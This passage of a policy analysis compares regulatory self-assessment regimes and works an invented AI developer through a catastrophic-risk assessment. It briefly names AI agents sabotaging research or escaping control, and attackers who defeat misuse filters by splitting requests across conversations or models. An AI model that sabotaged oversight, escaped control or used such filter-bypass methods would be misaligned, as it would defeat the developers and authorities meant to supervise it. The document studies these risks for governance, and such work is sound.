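The first assessments were due in August 2023, but most readers saw them only in November 2024. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed them in March 2025 found that companies focused on harmful content posted by users and said much less about their own design choices, such as the systems that recommend the next video. The reports also contained little data that outsiders could use to check whether the safeguards worked. These groups campaign for stricter rules, but readers can compare their criticism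 with the published reports, which nobody outside the supervisor can do with an ORSA.

In preliminary findings in July 2025, the Commission identified a similar fault at the online marketplace Temu. It considered Temu's 2024 risk assessment inaccurate because the company had relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission's test purchases showed that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products such as unsafe toys. These purchases were important because a supervisor who had only read Temu's assessment would have had difficulty telling that it was wrong.

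Enforcement has been slower when the dispute is over an assessment's quality rather than its absence. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. It is easy to establish whether a company has missed a deadline or withheld data, but harder to judge whether it has considered risks to elections carefully enough.

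### Hazardous sites under the Seveso rules

In 1976, a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud of toxic dioxin. The EU rules named after the town, now in their third version, cover about 12,000 industrial sites. An operator's duties depend on how much dangerous material is on the site. An operator with 10 tonnes of chlorine must have a written policy on preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, the operator must also produce a safety report.

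In this report, the operator must show that it has identified the possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit their effects, and prepared an emergency plan. It sends the report to the authority before a new site starts operating. The authority examines the report and tells the operator its conclusions. The authority must prohibit the site from operating if the safety measures are seriously deficient.

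The rules for chemical sites put the burden of proof on the operator, so doubt counts against the company, at least in principle. By contrast, an insurance supervisor who dislikes an ORSA has to justify any capital add-on, and under the Digital Services Act the Commission has to establish a breach.

The operator must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and when new facts justify it, including lessons from near misses. Before making a change to the site that could significantly affect the danger, it must update the report and inform the authority. Inspectors normally visit these sites every year, unless the authority bases its inspection programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. People living nearby can ask to read the report, but the operator may remove confidential parts.

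The directive sets no maximum probability for an accident, so countries judge the reports differently. The Dutch limit for nearby homes is a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at the site would kill someone who was always home. Germany has traditionally relied more on technical standards and safe distances. A duty to demonstrate safety can evidently work with or without a numerical limit, though a limit makes it easier to see when an operator has failed.

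Neither version protects against an accident that nobody has put in the report. In September 2001, a store of rejected ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed 31 people. The factory was subject to the Seveso rules, but its hazard studies hadn't analysed an explosion in that warehouse. The EU then amended the directive to cover this kind of material explicitly, but the amendment doesn't help with other hazards that everyone overlooks.

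Under the Seveso directive, authorities must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could set off an accident at another. The operators must exchange information and take it into account in their reports. AI developers that rely on the same cloud provider have a comparable problem. But only sites covered by the directive count as full members of these groups. In 2019, a fire in Rouen burned thousands of tonnes of chemicals at a site with a safety report and in a neighbouring warehouse that the directive didn't cover.

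### The regimes side by side

| | EU ORSA | US ORSA | Banks' ICAAP | Digital Services Act | Seveso safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Being an insurer under Solvency II | Premiums of $500 million, or $1 billion for a group | Being a bank | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Amount of dangerous material on site |
| Frequency | Yearly for most, and after significant change | Yearly, and after significant change | Ongoing, with a yearly review for large banks | Yearly, and before critical new features | Before operation, before major changes, and at least every five years |
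| Recipient | Insurance supervisor | State insurance commissioner | Banking supervisor | Commission and a national authority | National or local authority |
| Publication | No | No | No, though the resulting requirement is often public | Yes, redacted and after the audit | On request, with confidential parts removed |
| Outside check | Supervisor's review | State analysis and examinations | Supervisor's review and inspections | Yearly audit, plus the Commission | Authority's examination and inspections |
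| Consequence | Orders to fix faults; rarely extra capital | Further examination; fines for late filing | Capital requirement for that bank, and orders | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Ban on operating if measures are seriously deficient |

The Digital Services Act is closest to AI law in subject, since it covers large technology companies whose products change constantly, and some of these companies also develop frontier models. For catastrophic risk, the closest precedent is the Seveso rules, because they address single accidents that could kill people who have no connection with the company, a harm the operator can't make up for with capital. The operator must show that its safeguards are adequate before it starts operating, and the authority can stop it if they are not.

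The review cycle is far too slow for AI, although the duty to report major changes in advance would cover some of what happens between reviews. A threshold based on computing would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing, whereas twenty-five tonnes of chlorine will be as dangerous in ten years as today. Nor can anyone calculate the harm from a model that helps with a biological weapon the way chemists can calculate how far a cloud of chlorine will drift.

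The Seveso III Directive's most important weakness as a template for AI is that each safety report covers only one site. A chemical company with ten large plants writes ten reports, and the directive doesn't require it to add up the risks or test its plans for the next few years. This is tolerable because an accident at one plant doesn't usually cause an accident at another in a different city. A developer's models are harder to assess separately because they may share safeguards that fail for all of them at once.

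## A worked self-assessment for an AI developer

Alder, a frontier developer, and all its figures are invented. No company is known to assess its catastrophic risk this way. The illustrative design draws on the insurance rules, the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and documents that developers already publish. Someone else could reasonably make different choices at several points.

Alder sells a large model and a cheaper, smaller one. Its staff also use a stronger, unreleased model, mostly to write code for training its successors. The company releases a new or updated model about every five weeks. In January 2027, it starts a catastrophic-risk self-assessment covering the next twelve months. It plans to start selling the stronger model in June and to win many more customers over the year.

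### Scope, people and risks

The assessment covers all three models, any model in training, and every use of them inside the company. The European Commission's Code of Practice allows one Model Report for several models if a company cannot explain how it manages the risks of one without referring to the others. Alder meets this condition because its models share filters and monitoring.

Staff first list every route through which a person or an AI agent can reach a model, such as the public app, contractors' accounts, research tools and test environments, and record which safeguards are on for each. This takes a few days and may be the most useful part of the assessment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran contractor chats through one such route without bioweapon filters.

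The safety team writes the first draft and an independent risk officer checks it, as proposed earlier. Each risk has one owner, an executive with the power to change whatever causes it.

To find risks, staff start from a disaster and ask how a model could contribute to it, then start from what a model can do and ask where that could lead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends using both approaches in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. Staff then check the risks they found against *California SB 53* (2025), which defines catastrophic risk through three kinds of model behaviour: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escape from control. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical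 developer, adds large-scale manipulation of the public.

| Risk | Owner | What Alder measures | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use a model to build a weapon or attack infrastructure | Head of product | Serious misuse attempts that succeed | 50 a year |
| AI agents sabotage the company's work or escape its control | Head of research | Unchecked changes to training or monitoring code | Zero |
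| Someone steals a model | Head of security | Practice break-ins that reach a full copy | Zero |
| Customers manipulate the public on a large scale | Head of product | Campaigns that run for over a week before Alder notices | Two a year |
| Capabilities arrive before the safeguards for them | Head of research | Time between the two | Safeguards ready three months early |

The last row builds on the Code's requirement that signatories estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution. Because the limits are in different units, Alder also estimates a range of probabilities for each risk and compares the total with an overall limit, as described earlier.

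Alder's staff write their own scenarios before they see the two that an authority would set for every developer. In one of METR's sample scenarios, an AI model does much of a company's research and has also written most of the software that oversees it. Alder adapts this scenario to its own research tools and adds another, in which a competitor tightens its filters and the users it blocks move to Alder, doubling misuse attempts there.

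### Evidence that the safeguards work

According to METR's template, a developer should test how far a safeguard works as planned, how far people can get around it, and how likely either is to change. The result depends on how good the testers are. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes one way to check this. The company set a goal of building an automated attacker at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In October, it reported meeting this goal after comparing the attacker with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but Alder could use the same method under its risk officer's supervision.

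A percentage means little without the number of tests it is based on. To show with 95% confidence that a filter stops at least 99.5% of attempts, Alder needs about 600 independent tests with no failures. Even a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts would meet that standard only a little more than half the time. With 1,300 tests and up to two failures allowed, the confidence is about the same, but a 99.9% filter passes 86% of the time. Alder therefore runs the larger test.

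The filter also has to be running on every route. If it stops 99.5% of the attempts it screens but 5% of attempts arrive by a route without it, Alder stops only 94.5% overall. With 10,000 attempts a year, about 550 would succeed instead of 50.

### The misuse projection

Alder counts a serious misuse attempt when someone uses a model to pursue a weapon or an attack on infrastructure. One person pursuing one goal counts once, however many messages they send. Last year, Alder recorded 2,000 attempts. Its safeguards stopped 99% of them, and the other 20 succeeded, which is within the board's limit of 50.

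Under its plan for the coming year, Alder will have far more customers and so will face 10,000 attempts. In early tests, the safeguards stop only 98% of attempts on the stronger model, which is better at following disguised requests. Successes would therefore rise to 10,000 × 2% = 200, four times the limit of 50. To stay within the limit, Alder must improve the safeguards to stop at least 99.5% of attempts before it releases the model.

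| Case | Attempts a year | Share stopped | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 2,000 | 99% | 20 |
| New model, no growth | 2,000 | 98% | 40 |
| Growth, current model only | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| The plan | 10,000 | 98% | 200 |
| The plan with better safeguards | 10,000 | 99.5% | 50 |
| The same, if attempts double | 20,000 | 99.5% | 100 |

Alder would exceed the limit through growth alone, even if it never released the new model. It would stay within the limit if it released the model but did not grow. A review carried out only at each release would probably miss this, because no release causes the growth.

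The limit has to apply to the yearly rate after release. If Alder counted successes by calendar year, it could postpone the release to December and report about 35 for the year, from eleven months at the old rate and one at the new. It would appear to comply even though successes were now occurring at a rate of 200 a year.

### What the count leaves out

The most important omission is how much harm a single success could do. Someone who gets past a filter may obtain a page they could have found in a textbook or the one missing step in making a weapon, and either counts as one success.

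A stronger model also makes each success more dangerous. Suppose one success in a million leads to a catastrophe with the current model, and one in 100,000 with the new one. Twenty successes a year with the current model mean a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000. Fifty with the new one mean 50 in 100,000, so Alder could meet its limit on the number of successes while its risk rose 25-fold. A risk limit of 10 in 100,000 would allow only ten successes with the new model, and the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. Nobody can estimate these probabilities with any confidence, but limiting only the number of successes is worse because it ignores severity altogether.

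Alder therefore has outside specialists sort the successes by severity. For the worst class, where the model gave dangerous help that the person could not easily have got elsewhere, a single confirmed case leads to an early assessment.

The count also omits successes that Alder never noticed. If its reviewers find only half, last year's true figure was 40. METR warns that attackers can split a task into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several models, so no single company sees the whole attempt. And the calculation treats attempts as independent, although attackers share methods that work.

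### The reverse stress test and the decisions

For its reverse stress test, Alder asks what could push the number of successful attempts above 50. The obvious candidate is a shared method of getting past the filters. At 10,000 attempts a year, about 27 arrive each day. If a method that works every time circulates for two weeks, about 380 attempts succeed, however good the filters were before.

At 99.5%, ordinary successes use up the whole limit, so the engineers aim for 99.7%, which would mean 30 ordinary successes a year and leave room for 20 more. A method that always works would produce those 20 in less than a day, so Alder must also be able to find and block such a method within hours. The risk officer tests this by secretly giving a working method to a hired tester and timing the response.

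The board then makes these decisions:

- Alder will not put the stronger model on general sale until tests show that its safeguards stop at least 99.5% of attempts.
- From June, it may sell the model to vetted customers, as long as they account for no more than 500 attempts a year. At 98%, that means 10 successes.
- It will stop accepting new customers for its current models if attempts on them reach a yearly rate of 4,000, which at 99% means 40 successes, until the filters improve.
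- It will move 15 engineers from product work to safeguards this month.

The Code supports acting this early. Signatories must take appropriate measures if they can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, not only once they have. But a company may foresee few such risks without a projection.

These are conditions, which are stricter than goals. If Alder's engineers miss 99.5%, Alder delays the general release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the safety goals in Anthropic's public roadmap, by contrast, are not hard commitments.

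### Written challenge and approval

The risk officer's opinion contains one serious objection, which is that the testers made each request in a single conversation. When the officer's staff split requests over several conversations, the safeguards stopped only 97%, which would mean 300 successes. The safety team accepts this figure in writing and agrees that the safeguards must also stop 99.5% of split requests. The board committee reads the objection and the reply before it decides.

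Alder also hires outside reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the terms of a similar METR review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. They expect different terms in future. Under such terms, readers have no assurance that a company will behave as well when the conclusions are worse. Alder gives its reviewers raw test results and may remove only details that would help an attacker.

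Two more rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are worth copying: outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so an engineer who knows that a filter was off in March can say so. The contents list of Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Alder might use a model to find arithmetic errors and missing evidence, but it should not count a model's opinion of its own safety as an independent check.

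The board committee approves the assessment in the seventh week. The minutes record which figures the directors questioned and why they chose a limited release over a delay.

### Submission and feedback

Alder sends the full assessment to the EU AI Office within five business days, the Code's deadline for an updated Model Report. It attaches at least five random samples of testers' prompts and the model's replies from each relevant test, as the Code requires, and officials can ask for more. Alder also sends California a summary of the part on internal use and publishes a shorter version of the assessment with fixed contents.

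In this illustration, the office writes back six weeks later to ask how Alder recognises one person using several accounts, and gives the company two months to test this. Alder finds that it has counted some attempts several times and missed others, and corrects both figures. The next assessment, in July, starts with the office's open questions and a comparison of January's forecasts with what happened. If attempts reached a yearly rate of 7,000 by June when Alder had forecast 4,000, the staff must explain the difference before they forecast anything else.

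### Triggers for an early assessment

Some changes cannot wait until July. Alder's risk policy therefore defines four triggers.

| Trigger | Alder's definition | Deadline for the new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A capability threshold | A model succeeds at least half the time on hacking tasks that take a typical expert eight hours, or reaches a similar level in biology or AI research | Before anyone else gets access |
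| A new kind of internal use | Agents begin to choose experiments, approve code or write monitoring software | Before the use starts |
| A serious incident or near miss | A model harms someone outside the company, or gets around a control | 30 days |
| A breach of security | An outsider or unauthorised employee reaches a model's weights, or a main safeguard is off for a day | 30 days |

The hacking threshold comes from METR's template, where it is only an example. Alder reassesses just the risks affected by the change and then the company's total risk, so an early assessment may take a week or two.

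Automated research needs a trigger based on what staff let the agents do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or whether automation has helped double the speed of AI progress. The company may need months of data to establish either, but Alder knows the same day if it has given an agent permission to approve code.

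An early assessment does not replace an incident report, which has shorter deadlines. Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A cycle for releases a few weeks apart

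Alder releases a model every five weeks, but a full assessment takes seven, so if every release needed one, each assessment would begin before the last had finished. With yearly assessments, about ten releases would pass between one assessment and the next. Quarterly assessments would occupy staff for 28 weeks of the year. Alder therefore carries out a full assessment every six months, which matches the Code's usual interval for updating reports on the most capable models.

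Between full assessments, each release gets a check that takes a few days. The board has approved a set of conditions, including the highest test scores allowed, the number of misuse attempts, the ways people can access each model and the share of attempts that the safeguards must stop. If a new model meets all of them, the risk officer signs a two-page note and the release goes ahead. Otherwise, Alder has to reassess the affected risks first. Anthropic's policy similarly suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so that not every release needs a new one.

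The check must compare each model with the one in the last full assessment, because small changes add up. Suppose the safeguards stop 99.5% of attempts in January and each of the next three releases lowers that by 0.2 percentage points. Each drop looks small, but with 10,000 attempts a year, the number that succeed rises from 50 to 110.

Alder also runs automated tests during training. The template suggests running them each time the effective computing power doubles, and before a model gets new tools or new teams of users. Alder updates the figures on internal use for California every three months.

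### Would it become paperwork?

This has happened before. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, welcomes the removal of some old requirements that seemed to distort the company's safety work. Insurers' reports have also filled up with stock phrases, and Alder's design doesn't rule out the same problems.

Twenty people working for seven weeks twice a year amount to about six full-time staff, which is a modest cost. The greater danger is that they produce a document nobody uses. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August, but a changed rating is useful only if it changes what the company does.

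Alder's board therefore keeps a list of the decisions each assessment changed. If two assessments in a row change no decisions, the board asks an outside reviewer to find out why. The company may be taking little risk, or its managers may have learned which answers cause no trouble.

### Would competition override it?

The strongest objection is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world could be less safe. Anthropic makes this argument openly. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, and the current version drops that commitment for this reason.

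The argument has some merit, but any company can use it to justify almost any risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep" when developers judge their models by how much risk they add to what already exists. If two competitors take turns setting their limit on successful misuse 20% above the other's, a limit of 50 passes 100 after four increases.

Companies do sometimes accept a commercial cost. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The news is only days old, and one company's pause is weak evidence of what the others will do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps (Amodei, 2026), so he apparently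 does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

A self-assessment makes giving in to this pressure harder to hide, though it cannot remove the pressure. Alder must state its own figure of 200 successes first and put any comparison with competitors in a separate section. If the board still wants to exceed its limit, it has to vote to do so and tell the authority. If several developers reported such votes, the authority would have good evidence for a common minimum standard, which would protect careful developers from being undercut. Without a law setting such a standard, competition would probably override many assessments.

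### Could an authority judge it?

When the European Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also complained that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments.

Those experts assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the strictest duties. If 15 companies each sent two assessments a year, and four officials spent four weeks on each assessment, the reading would take about ten full-time staff. Even the 36-person unit that evaluates models could do this, though it would have fewer people left to run tests.

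Much of the work also requires less expertise than the objection implies. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish unsolved scientific problems from cases where people agree on good practice but do not follow it. An official can ask whether a filter was on all year, or why a company expects five times as many attempts but no more successes, without knowing how to measure a model's capacity for deception.

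Officials cannot tell from the document whether the safeguards stop 98% of attempts, so they should choose a few figures in each assessment and test them, or hire someone who can.

### A checklist for judging an assessment

This checklist is part of the same illustration. A reader with little time should start with the questions on plans, unwelcome events and changed decisions, because a company that has only described its existing safeguards will struggle to answer them.

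| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which models and uses does the assessment cover? | It omits internal models, contractors or test environments |
| Who owns each risk, and who checks the owner? | One executive does both |
| What are the limits, and when did the board set them? | The board set them after seeing the results, or used only words such as "low" |
| What will next year's plans do to the figures? | The figures describe only today's models |
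| What if attempts double, or safeguards fail twice as often? | The company has not calculated this |
| How many tests support each percentage, and how skilled were the testers? | The percentage appears alone |
| Was each safeguard on for every route, all year? | The only evidence comes from tests |
| How bad could a single failure be? | The company counts failures without sorting them by severity |
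| What would push the company over its limit? | The reverse stress test ends within the limit |
| How did the last forecasts turn out? | There is no comparison, or the assumptions changed without explanation |
| Who disagreed, and what was the reply? | Nobody objected in writing |
| Which decision changed as a result? | None did |
| What would lead to an early assessment? | The policy mentions only "significant change" |
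| What did the company leave out, and why? | It gives no reasons |
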